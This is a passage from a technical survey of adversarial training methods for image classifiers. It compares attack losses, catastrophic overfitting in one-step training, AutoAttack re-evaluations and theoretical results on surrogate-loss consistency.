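| MMA, $d_{\max}=32/255$ | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA offered a better balance across attack sizes than either PGD network, although TRADES was much stronger at 8/255. At a training bound of 24/255, PGD failed, with only 10.9% clean accuracy. Raising the bound gradually over the first 50 passes increased clean accuracy to 58.36%, so training with a shared loss can also benefit from starting with smaller perturbations.

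Croce and Hein later measured 41.44% robust accuracy for the MMA network at 8/255, 5.7 points below the original figure. The original test used 320 attacks per image, all of them forms of PGD, and neither it nor a gradient-free check on 100 images revealed the weakness. Under AutoAttack, the MMA network was less robust than the network from Mądry's group, and it was also less accurate on clean images. The method did better in other settings. On MNIST its robust accuracy was 91.40%, compared with 88.50% for Mądry's network, and with Euclidean perturbations on CIFAR-10 its accuracy was only 0.09 points below the reported figure.

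### Attacks penalised for visible change

With a bound of 16/255, some perturbations change what a person sees in the image, so the original label may no longer be right. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) address this in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* with oracle-aligned training, which is designed to make the model's predictions match the judgement of an "oracle", meaning a human observer.

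For part of training, the attack maximises cross-entropy minus a penalty for visible change:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \text{CE}(x+\delta) - \lambda\,\text{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)$$

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network. Despite its name, it is a distance, so a higher value means a more visible difference. The weights are trained to minimise a TRADES-like loss that does not contain the LPIPS penalty.

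Addepalli and colleagues report better robustness than PGD training and TRADES at both 16/255 and the usual 8/255. The penalty lets the attack pass over some perturbations that cause misclassification, but only in favour of less visible ones. If $\lambda=1$, a perturbation with a cross-entropy of 2.0 and an LPIPS of 0.8 scores 1.2, which is lower than the 1.4 for one with values of 1.5 and 0.1. The method therefore depends on how well LPIPS matches human judgement, as well as on the attack.

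### Learned attackers

A second neural network can also produce the perturbations. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses such an attacker network, whose last layer keeps every pixel change within the bound. One version receives only the image, a second also receives the gradient of the loss, and a third applies the second version twice to imitate two attack steps.

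In the main version of the method, the attacker and the classifier both use cross-entropy as their loss. The attacker uses one set of weights to maximise the average loss over all training images, whereas PGD solves a new problem for each image. The attacker can learn patterns common to many perturbations and needs only one or two image gradients, but it can fail on an unusual image where PGD would succeed. Jiang and colleagues report that the method gives higher robust accuracy than PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with less computation.

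Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) use a related method that trains a network to generate varied attacks. Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack and measured 34.95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the reported 37.40%, and 87.99% on MNIST, compared with the reported 94.61%. The drop on CIFAR-10 is no larger than for standard adversarial training, so replacing PGD with a learned attacker need not cause severe gradient masking.

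### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced this method, which penalizes the distance between clean and perturbed logits. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they trained against a targeted attack, which aims at a single wrong class.

An attack that targets a randomly chosen class has a much narrower aim than one that seeks any error. Suppose a perturbation can move an image into only one of the 999 wrong classes. The attack has a 1 in 999 chance of targeting that class. On nearly every attempt, the network would train on a perturbation that may be harmless, and the logit penalty would make its output even less sensitive to it.

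Kannan and colleagues reported that accuracy under a targeted PGD attack rose from 1.5% for the previous best defence to 27.9%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.6% with the same perturbation bound of 16/255, using a targeted PGD attack with many more steps. The adversarial examples still existed but took more steps to find. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that training on targeted examples departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, so the justification for that problem no longer applies.

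Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) reached a less sweeping conclusion in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They found that two faster variants, which use no attack in training, only made adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. Adversarial logit pairing could provide some real robustness, especially when combined with standard adversarial training, but much less than claimed. The measured robustness also depended heavily on the settings of the PGD attack used for testing. The logit penalty itself may therefore be useful, as the similar penalty in TRADES is, but in TRADES the attack maximizes the same penalty that the weights are trained to reduce.

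### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang proposed feature scattering in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-Based Adversarial Training* (2019). The attack perturbs a whole batch of images to maximise the optimal transport distance between the clean and perturbed features. This is the smallest total distance over all ways of matching one set of features to the other. The attack does not use the labels, but the weights are trained to minimise cross-entropy with them.

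A large change in the features does not necessarily bring an image closer to misclassification. Suppose the attack can choose two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $a^2+b^2\le 1$, which change the features by $(4a,\,b)$, and the network is correct when its score, $0.6-b$, is positive. An attack that maximizes the feature change chooses $a=1$ or $a=-1$ with $b=0$. This leaves the score at 0.6, as on the clean image, so the network still classifies the image correctly. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose $b=1$, where the score is −0.4 and the network is wrong.

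More training does not correct this. The network can keep its training loss low as long as the features vary most in a direction that does not affect the class, because the attack then changes them in that direction. This cannot happen with an exact attack on a shared loss, which always finds the perturbation that raises the training loss most.

Zhang and Wang reported 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 47.04% reported for the network from Mądry's group. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and Wang's network fell to 36.64% and Mądry's to 44.04%. When Croce and Hein ran individual attacks on Zhang and Wang's network, accuracy was 64.42% under PGD on cross-entropy, 48.96% under untargeted DLR and 37.29% under targeted DLR, so changing the loss and attacking each wrong class both exposed many more errors. Random search without gradients reduced accuracy to 59.12%, further than the cross-entropy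 attack did, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

The MMA network had a different weakness. Changing the loss alone barely changed its accuracy, which was 50.12% under cross-entropy and 50.26% under untargeted DLR. Accuracy fell to 41.74% only under targeted DLR, when the attack tried each wrong class.

### How large an error the attack can overlook

Two other methods had losses of robustness similar to that of feature scattering. Adversarial interpolation, by Zhang and Xu (2020), moves an image's features towards those of another training image and softens the label. (Jiang and colleagues describe this attack as maximising a similarity in their introduction, but their formula minimises it.) Sensible adversarial learning, by Kim and Wang (2020), limits how far the attack may push an image. The table gives Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.031 for TRADES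 and 8/255 for the others:

| Training method | Clean | Reported robust | Cross-entropy attack | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Mądry's group) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Learned attacker (Jang and colleagues) | 78.91% | 37.40% | 37.76% | 34.96% | 34.95% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
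| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 34.22% |

The gap between the cross-entropy attack and targeted DLR is at most three points in the first three rows, about eight for MMA and more than twenty for the last three methods. High clean accuracy together with a large gap is a reason to distrust a reported gain in robustness.

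Much of this pattern fits a difference in how large an error each attack can miss. With ten classes, an exact maximiser of cross-entropy can miss a misclassification only if the strongest wrong logit leads the correct one by no more than 2.20. The exact version of the friendly attack misses only errors smaller than $\rho$, which is small by design. The exact MMA attack always stops at or before the first misclassification. A feature-distance attack has no such limit, because its objective does not refer to the correct class, and a targeted attack has no limit for the classes it does not target. With either of these attacks, training can leave large errors in place without raising the training loss.

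This property is only part of the explanation, because practical attacks are not exact. MMA's objective covers every misclassification, yet its network still lost almost six points under AutoAttack, probably because PGD did not find the nearest boundary. Feature scattering takes only one attack step, so part of its failure may come from a weak search. Croce and Hein found that PGD with very large steps worked better against the sensible adversarial learning network than their own version with automatic step sizes. They suggest that such defences change the loss surface so that ordinary gradient steps no longer work well.

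## Does the attack loss matter more when the attack takes only one step?

A poor loss weakens a one-step attack more than a ten-step attack, because the one-step attack cannot change direction. It computes the gradient of the loss once and uses the sign of each entry to move the corresponding pixel value by up to the full allowance. Sriramanan and colleagues therefore argue that a better attack loss should help most in one-step training.

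Suppose an image has logits (3, 2, 1), with the first class correct, and raising one pixel value changes the three logits at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.5. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that pixel value is −0.03, so a one-step attack lowers the pixel value by 8 units. The margin loss here depends only on the first two logits and has a gradient of +0.1, so a one-step attack on the margin raises the pixel value by 8 units.

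With several steps, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can reverse an early move in the wrong direction. If changes to other pixel values bring the logits to (2, 2.5, 0.5), the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixel value becomes +0.01, and the attack starts to raise it. The gradients of cross-entropy and the margin loss can differ in sign only when there are at least two wrong classes.

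### How the network defeats a single step

One step can also fail whichever of these losses it uses. Let a single number $d$ between −1 and 1 stand for the perturbation, and let the margin loss be

$$M(d) = -0.5 + 4d(1-d).$$

At $d=0$ the slope is positive, so FGSM jumps to $d=1$, where the margin is −0.5 and the prediction is correct. It skips $d=0.5$, where the margin is +0.5 and the prediction is wrong. In a two-class problem, FGSM makes the same jump with cross-entropy.

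Training can produce such a surface because the weight update uses only the image at $d=1$, where the loss is already low. A random start can help because a step of the same size from $d=-0.5$ ends at 0.5, where the attack finds the error. But the network can then learn a surface on which that attack also misses errors, which results in the sudden collapse known as catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) recorded the collapse by saving a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two saved versions, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero, so the single step no longer pointed towards the errors that PGD found.

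Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but accuracy under PGD-10 lost between 69% and 77% of its starting value. The training loss barely penalized the collapse because it measured only the errors that the one-step attack could find.

Some signs appear earlier. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step already lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. In Pan's runs, the cosine similarity declined over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell.

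### Guided Adversarial Training

Guided Adversarial Training (GAT), by Sriramanan and colleagues, adapts their GAMA attack to one-step training. With $p$ and $q$ for the predicted probabilities on the clean and perturbed images, its two losses are

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log q_y + \lambda\|q-p\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{train}} = -\log p_y + \lambda\|q-p\|_2^2.$$

The attack first changes every pixel value by $+\epsilon/2$ or $-\epsilon/2$ at random, then takes one sign step of size $\epsilon$ and projects the result back into the allowed set.

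The attack and the weight update share the squared-distance term but use different cross-entropy terms: the attack raises cross-entropy on the perturbed image, while the weight update lowers it on the clean one. The paper's text describes a single loss for both steps, but its algorithm uses these two. In every other iteration, the attack drops the distance term and maximises cross-entropy alone. In those iterations, the training loss depends on the perturbation only through a distance that the attack does not maximise, as in adversarial logit pairing.

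The alternation may keep the distance term from working against the attack. On a ResNet-18, $\lambda$ starts at 10 and rises to 40 late in training. If the clean logits are (3, 2, 1) and the random start changes them to (3.1, 1.9, 1), the attack's coefficient on the correct logit is −0.30 from cross-entropy and +0.26 from the distance when $\lambda=10$, so the attack still lowers that logit slightly. When $\lambda=40$, the distance contributes +1.03, and the attack makes the network more confident in the right answer. Unlike a longer attack, a single-step attack has no later steps in which it could correct this.

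Sriramanan and colleagues compared GAT with other methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks and $\epsilon=8/255$. R-MGM is an earlier one-step method that penalises the distance between the logits on two differently perturbed images. TR-GAT keeps the TRADES training loss but replaces its KL attack with a ten-step GAMA attack in alternate iterations.

| Training method | Attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
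|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | One step | 82.83% | 43.12% |
| R-MGM | One step | 82.29% | 43.72% |
| GAT | One step | 80.49% | 47.30% |
| PGD training | Multi-step | 82.67% | 44.57% |
| TRADES | Multi-step | 81.73% | 48.75% |
| TR-GAT | Multi-step | 81.32% | 49.62% |

GAT was 4.2 points more robust than Wong and colleagues' method and 2.3 points less accurate on clean images. It was also more robust than PGD training, but not more robust than TRADES. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, GAT was 7.1 points more robust than Wong and colleagues' method and also more accurate on clean images, but it was still 2.9 points less robust than TRADES.

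Adding the guided attack to TRADES (TR-GAT) gained only 0.9 points on the smaller network and 0.1 on the larger one. Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that the guided attack helps one-step training much more than multi-step training. However, TR-GAT changes only the attack, whereas GAT also adds a penalty to the training loss. Switching from PGD training to TRADES, which adds a similar penalty to multi-step training, also raised robust accuracy by 4.2 points. The penalty could therefore account for most of GAT's gain.

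R-MGM is some evidence against that reading, since it has a distance penalty yet gained only 0.6 points over Wong and colleagues' method. But its penalty compares two perturbed images, so it does not directly pull the model's output on a perturbed image towards its output on the clean one. Testing different values of $\lambda$ cannot resolve the question either, because GAT uses the same $\lambda$ in both losses.

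### A margin attack with local linearisation

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the curvature that lets a single step miss errors. Their method, SEAT, measures how far the loss $\ell$ departs from a straight-line prediction made at the clean image:

$$E(\delta) = \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

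If the loss rises from 0.5 on the clean image to 1.5 on the perturbed image, but its slope predicts a rise of only 0.4, then $E$ is 0.6. In Li and Yu's experiments, this error jumped when FGSM training collapsed and stayed negligible in TRADES.

The attack and the weights use the following losses, where $M$ is the margin loss:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = M + \lambda E, \qquad L_{\text{train}} = |\text{CE}-b| + b + \lambda E.$$

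Here the two losses share the linearity term but have separate classification terms. The constant $b$ comes from flooding, a technique that stops cross-entropy from approaching zero. For example, if $b=0.5$ and the cross-entropy is 0.3, the update raises the cross-entropy.

On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, SEAT with flooding reached 78.9% clean accuracy and 50.9% under fifty-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 81.0% and 49.0% for TRADES. TRADES was slightly more robust under AutoAttack, with 46.4% accuracy to SEAT's 45.8%, but it took 22 hours to train, compared with about 45 minutes for SEAT. SEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.3 points higher than that of one-step training from a random start.

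Li and Yu also tested GAT, which reached 39.0% under AutoAttack, eight points less than Sriramanan and colleagues reported. The two papers used different training schedules, so SEAT's lead over GAT may not come from the difference between their loss functions.

Li and Yu removed the parts of SEAT separately:

| Version | Parts that remain | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Margin attack, linearity term, flooding | 45.8% |
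| Without the proposed attack | Linearity term in training, flooding | 44.3% |
| Without flooding | Margin attack, linearity term | 44.3% |
| Without linearisation | Margin attack, flooding | 42.2% |

Removing the linearity term reduced robust accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 1.5 points for removing the attack. Li and Yu do not say what replaced the attack, so the smaller drop could come from removing the margin loss, the linearity term in the attack, or both. Robust accuracy did not collapse to zero in any version, so these runs measure robustness but not the prevention of catastrophic overfitting.

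Li and Yu also claim that the margin attack helps one-step training more than multi-step training. As evidence, they plot the loss around randomly selected images. The surface looks slightly flatter with the margin attack, especially after one-step training. They report no accuracies for this comparison.

### NuAT and a common benchmark

Nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), which the GAT researchers published in 2021, treats the changes in a batch's outputs as one matrix with a row for each image. It penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. If two images both have an output change of (1, 0), the nuclear norm is 1.41. If their changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 2, although the sum of squares is 2 in both cases. The penalty therefore favours changes that share a direction, although Pan describes the opposite effect. As in GAT, the attack maximises the added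 term only in alternate steps.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained these and other fast methods under the same protocol, with three runs each. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. N-FGSM is one-step training with stronger initial noise.

| Method | Term added to the training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
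|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | None | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | None | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| GradAlign | Gradient misalignment | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| GAT | Squared output distance | 49.15 ± 0.15% | 22.06 ± 0.08% | 11.33 ± 0.06% |
| NuAT | Nuclear norm | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
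| PGD with averaged weights | None | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

On CIFAR-10, GAT and NuAT came within 1.4 points of multi-step training while taking about 40% as long. On the harder datasets, both were less robust than N-FGSM, which uses cross-entropy both for the attack and for training the weights. This is partly due to the strength of the penalty. Pan combined the nuclear norm with a squared distance between logits and reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 when the nuclear norm had a coefficient of 4. With a coefficient of 1.25 and a stronger squared-distance term, the same method reached 27.15%.

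### What prevents the collapse

N-FGSM and GradAlign show that one-step training can avoid collapse without a new attack loss. N-FGSM changes only the noise and the step. GradAlign keeps the cross-entropy attack and adds a regulariser that penalises differences in gradient direction between neighbouring points, so the regulariser must be preventing the collapse.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) changes only the shape of the step. Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values, because FGSM moves a value with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient. Their attack moves values with small gradients less. For a gradient of (1, 0.01), FGSM moves both values by 8 units, while their step with a norm setting of $p=32$ moves them by 8.0 and 6.9. The method lowers $p$ when the gradient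 is more concentrated, which shrinks the small moves further.

On ImageNet with $\epsilon=6/255$, this method kept 19.79% accuracy under fifty-step PGD, while FGSM training collapsed to 0.08%. The attack and the weight update both still used cross-entropy. The FGSM figure comes from an earlier paper, but the result is further evidence that the attack does not need a different loss.

But a regulariser is not always enough. With Pan's combination of nuclear-norm and squared-distance penalties, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to an AutoAttack accuracy of about 7.5%, while the other two averaged 50.67%. The parabola above suggests that this happens because a penalty on output distance can miss distortion that a linearity penalty detects. At $d=1$ the output is the same as on the clean image, so the distance penalty is zero, but the straight-line prediction is wrong by 4.

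Pan leaves both losses unchanged and resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. All four runs with this rule stayed robust, averaging 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the reset was triggered in only one. When Pan applied the rule to plain FGSM training, robust accuracy reached only 38.34%, so the penalties still contribute to robustness even though they do not reliably prevent collapse.

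The evidence that a new attack loss prevents collapse is much weaker. SEAT's margin attack still gave 42.2% robust accuracy without SEAT's linearity term, but random-start FGSM with cross-entropy also avoided collapse in Li and Yu's main comparison, at 41.5%. Elsewhere in the same paper, random-start FGSM has 0% robust accuracy, so whether it collapses varies between runs or settings. A convincing test would change only the attack loss and count collapses over many runs. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

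## What does theory guarantee when the losses are separate?

Mianjy and Arora proved the main theorems about training with two different losses. Their theorems cover two-class problems, where a separate attack loss cannot change the result of an exact attack but can make the worst perturbation easier to find. A second body of theory concerns whether minimising a surrogate loss under attack also minimises the 0-1 error under attack. With two classes, the answer depends only on the training loss.

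### The attack theorem

Mianjy and Arora analyse a network with one hidden layer of $m$ leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Training changes the hidden weights $W$, while the output weights stay fixed, here at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. The attack may move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$.

The theorem applies to an image if some allowed perturbation fools the network by a clear amount. Its signed score, divided by the overall size of the weights $\|W\|$, must be at most $-b$, where $b \ge 2\epsilon(1-\alpha)$. Let $q^*$ be the probability of the wrong class under this perturbation, and $\hat q$ the probability under the one that PGD returns. If PGD maximises reflected cross-entropy with a step size $\eta \le 1/\|W\|^2$, then after $T$ steps

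$$q^* \le 2\hat q + \frac{4\epsilon^2}{\eta T}.$$

If $\epsilon\|W\| = 1$, for example, 400 steps of the largest permitted size reduce the last term to 0.01.

Because of the factor of two, this inequality does not guarantee a misclassification. With $q^*=0.9$ and a last term of 0.01, $\hat q$ could be as low as 0.445, and the network would still classify the input correctly. A sharper inequality inside the proof guarantees that PGD, with enough steps, finds a misclassification whenever some allowed perturbation has a signed score below about −1.76.

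### Where concavity enters

The proof tracks the distance between PGD's current point and the effective perturbation. This distance is at most $\epsilon$ at the start, and each step shortens it while the current reflected loss is much worse than the effective perturbation's. Since the distance cannot fall below zero, PGD can take only a limited number of such steps before it reaches a comparable loss.

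Concavity guarantees that the steps are long enough. A concave curve lies below its tangents, so a tangent never underestimates how much the loss can still rise. If a large improvement is available, the slope must therefore be steep. For example, the tangent to reflected cross-entropy at a signed score of 4 gives a loss of 1.87 at a score of −2, where the true value is −0.13.

Ordinary cross-entropy is convex, so its tangents underestimate the loss. The tangent at a score of 4 gives a loss of 0.13 at a score of −2, where the true loss is 2.13. The argument therefore fails, because the slope can be almost flat even when the attack could still raise the loss a lot.

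The requirement that the perturbation succeed by a clear amount has a different origin. The network is not linear, because hidden units can switch between their two slopes as the image moves. Mianjy and Arora bound the effect of these switches by half the effective perturbation's score. (Their proof takes $\epsilon$ as the largest distance between two allowed points, but it can be $2\epsilon$, so the condition on $b$ appears to need another factor of two.)

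The argument also works for other concave losses. For two classes, the margin loss is minus the signed score, which is a straight line and therefore concave. If the effective perturbation has a signed score of $s^*$, the same steps with a suitable step size show that PGD on the margin loss reaches a score of at most

$$\frac{s^*}{2} + \frac{\epsilon\|W\|}{\sqrt T}.$$

Since $s^*$ is negative, this is a misclassification once $T$ is large enough. So the proof technique supports the margin loss at least as well as it supports reflected cross-entropy.

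### The training theorem

For training, Mianjy and Arora assume that a linear classifier can separate the two classes with a margin $\gamma$, meaning that every image lies at least that far from the boundary, and that $\epsilon < \gamma$. The attack maximises reflected cross-entropy, and the weights minimise ordinary cross-entropy on one new image at a time. To bring the robust error down to $2r$, training needs a number of updates of order

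$$\frac{1}{(\gamma-\epsilon)^2\, r^2}.$$

The robust error here counts only images on which some perturbation can fool the model by the amount $b$. The result holds on average over the random training images, and for some set of weights reached during training, not necessarily the last.

In the proof, each update increases the overlap between the weights and a fixed direction that separates the classes by an amount proportional to $(\gamma-\epsilon)\,\hat q$. The squared size of the weights grows by at most a constant per update, so after $T$ updates their size is at most of order $\sqrt T$. Since the overlap cannot exceed the size, the average of $\hat q$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/\big((\gamma-\epsilon)\sqrt T\big)$, which leads to the formula above.

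The argument uses only one property of the attack, which is that a perturbed image stays at least $\gamma-\epsilon$ from the boundary of the separating classifier. Every perturbation in the allowed set has this property, so the training lemma holds for any attack, including random noise, an attack that returns the clean image, and one that makes the network more confident in the right answer. However, the lemma guarantees a low loss only on the perturbations that the chosen attack produces.

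*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) had already proved a result of this kind for deep networks. Its theorem also allows any attack, and does not need linearly separable data. Training brings the loss on the attack's perturbations to within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable worst-case loss. But the theorem requires an extremely wide network. The sufficient width grows with the seventh power of the inverse tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the width by 128. The guarantee also does not cover attacks other than the one used in training.

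Mianjy and Arora close that gap with their attack theorem, which relates PGD's perturbation to the most effective one. An exact attack would also close it. If some allowed perturbation fools the network on an image, an exact attack gives $\hat q \ge 1/2$ on that image, so the share of such images, which is the full robust error, is at most twice the average of $\hat q$. This bound holds without any condition on $b$ and is the same for both versions of cross-entropy.

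### How much the guarantee covers

The condition on $b$ is more restrictive than it looks. With the weights scaled to size 1, moving an image by $\epsilon$ can change the network's output by at most $\epsilon$. If $\alpha=0.1$, $b$ must be at least $1.8\epsilon$. For a perturbation to bring the signed score down to $-1.8\epsilon$, the clean image must already have a score of $-0.8\epsilon$ or lower, which means the network misclassified it before the attack.

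The same calculation applies to any slope $\alpha$ below one half, including the common choice of 0.01. For these networks, the training theorem guarantees only a low error on clean images. Mianjy and Arora point out that shrinking the output weights can make $b$ arbitrarily small, but this shrinks the network's outputs by the same factor, so the problem remains. They describe removing $b$ as an open problem.

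The guarantee is strongest at $\alpha=1$, where the network is linear and $b$ can be zero. Even then, the bound on the number of updates is large. If images have length at most 1 and the margin is 0.1, guaranteeing a robust error of 10% takes up to 23 million updates for $\epsilon=0.05$ and 608 million for $\epsilon=0.09$. The attack also needs more steps as the weights grow, because its step size must shrink. In the worst case, total computation is of order $1/\big((\gamma-\epsilon)^4 r^5\big)$.

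At the other extreme, $\alpha=0$ gives an ordinary ReLU, and the bound becomes infinite. The networks in Mianjy and Arora's experiments on handwritten digits used ordinary ReLUs, so the theorems do not cover them.

### Calibration and consistency

These theorems assume that a perfectly robust classifier exists for the data. On other data, the robust error may remain high even if training reaches the lowest possible surrogate loss under attack.

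A surrogate loss is consistent if any sequence of classifiers that brings the average worst-case surrogate loss towards its lowest possible value also brings the robust error towards its lowest possible value. Calibration is the same requirement for a single input, whose label may be random. Without an attack, the two properties are equivalent for continuous losses that depend only on the signed score, and cross-entropy has both. With an attack, calibration is still necessary for consistency but no longer sufficient in general, because the allowed sets of neighbouring images overlap, so the classifier's scores on one set constrain its scores on others.

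*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated under attack for linear models. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to classifiers of any form. It showed that convex functions of the signed score, including cross-entropy, are never calibrated under attack and therefore never consistent.

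A simple distribution shows the failure. Suppose that all images lie in a small ball, that each label is a fair coin toss, and that the attack can move any image to any other point in the ball. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a robust error of 50%, which is the best possible. Another classifier outputs $+0.01$ at the centre of the ball and $-0.01$ everywhere else. The attack moves images labelled −1 to the centre and the others away from it, so the robust error is 100%. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, close to the lowest possible value of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Replacing 0.01 with smaller positive numbers brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to this minimum, while the robust error stays at 100%.

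The failure occurs because a convex loss is lowest on average at a score of zero when both labels are equally likely. Near zero, a tiny variation in the score is enough for the attack to reach both predictions. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this is the only obstacle. For a continuous, non-negative loss $\phi$ that never increases with the signed score and tends to zero, consistency under attack holds exactly when

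$$\inf_s\ \frac{\phi(s)+\phi(-s)}{2} < \phi(0).$$

In other words, committing to one class must give a lower average loss than a score of zero.

| Loss | Formula | $\phi(0)$ | Lowest average | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-s)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{s})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{s-1})$ | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
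| Ramp | $\min(1,\max(0,\,1-s))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Meunier and colleagues had proposed shifted losses of this kind and conjectured that they were consistent. For the ramp loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) extends such linear bounds to consistent losses more generally.

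The ramp loss is consistent but harder to optimise than cross-entropy. It is flat at 1 for every negative score, so a perturbed image that the network misclassifies contributes no gradient to the weight update, whereas cross-entropy is steepest on those images.

### When inconsistency matters

Cross-entropy fails in the coin-toss example because the labels are ambiguous. Meunier and colleagues also prove that if zero robust error is attainable, every loss that is calibrated without an attack is consistent under attack. Mianjy and Arora's data satisfy this condition because their margin exceeds the perturbation radius. Their use of cross-entropy for the weights therefore does not conflict with the negative result.

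Photographs with clear labels may come close to satisfying this assumption. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, observe that networks can easily reach 100% robust accuracy when trained on the training and test images together. This supports the assumption for those images, but fitting a finite set does not prove that it holds for the whole distribution.

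The 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds also proves bounds for convex losses on certain distributions where those losses are consistent. According to *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), later work by Frank characterises these distributions under suitable assumptions.

Restricting the classifier to one family, such as linear models, makes consistency harder to achieve. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) proves that no continuous surrogate is consistent for every distribution, which Awasthi and colleagues say holds even for linear models. This result need not contradict Frank and Niles-Weed's positive result, which allows classifiers of any form. The papers also treat a score of zero differently. The 2021 paper counts it as an error for both labels, and Meunier and colleagues object that convex losses then fail even without an attack.

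### Ramp-type and smooth losses for many classes

Awasthi and colleagues prove a guarantee for any number of classes. Their loss applies a ramp-type function to the gap between the correct logit and each wrong logit, then adds the results. If the worst-case value of this loss is within 0.02 of the lowest value in the chosen family of classifiers, the robust error is within two percentage points of the lowest in that family. The full bound also includes correction terms, which vanish in some cases, such as when zero robust error is attainable and the loss meets a further natural condition.

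Since the ramp is hard to optimise, they derive smooth adversarial losses from it. For two classes, these have the form

$$\Phi\big(s(0)\big) + \nu\,\Big|s(0) - \min_{\delta\in S} s(\delta)\Big|,$$

where $s(0)$ is the signed score on the clean image, $\Phi$ can be a scaled cross-entropy and $\nu$ is a weight. The second term penalises the largest drop in the score that an attack can cause. In the version for many classes, it penalises the largest change in the gaps between logits.

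The guarantee for the smooth losses is weaker than consistency. It bounds the excess robust error by the smooth loss minus the lowest value of the ramp-type loss. That value can be smaller than the lowest value of the smooth loss, so minimising the smooth loss may leave the bound well above zero. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves similar bounds for smooth versions of a family of losses that includes cross-entropy.

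Awasthi and colleagues also construct problems on which TRADES is inconsistent for linear models, even though zero robust error is attainable in one of them. The weight vector in these examples must have length 1, so training cannot lower the loss by scaling up the scores, as it can with a deep network.

They compared their algorithm, PSAL, with TRADES in Gowal and colleagues' set-up, with three runs each. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The PGD test maximises the margin loss for 40 steps.

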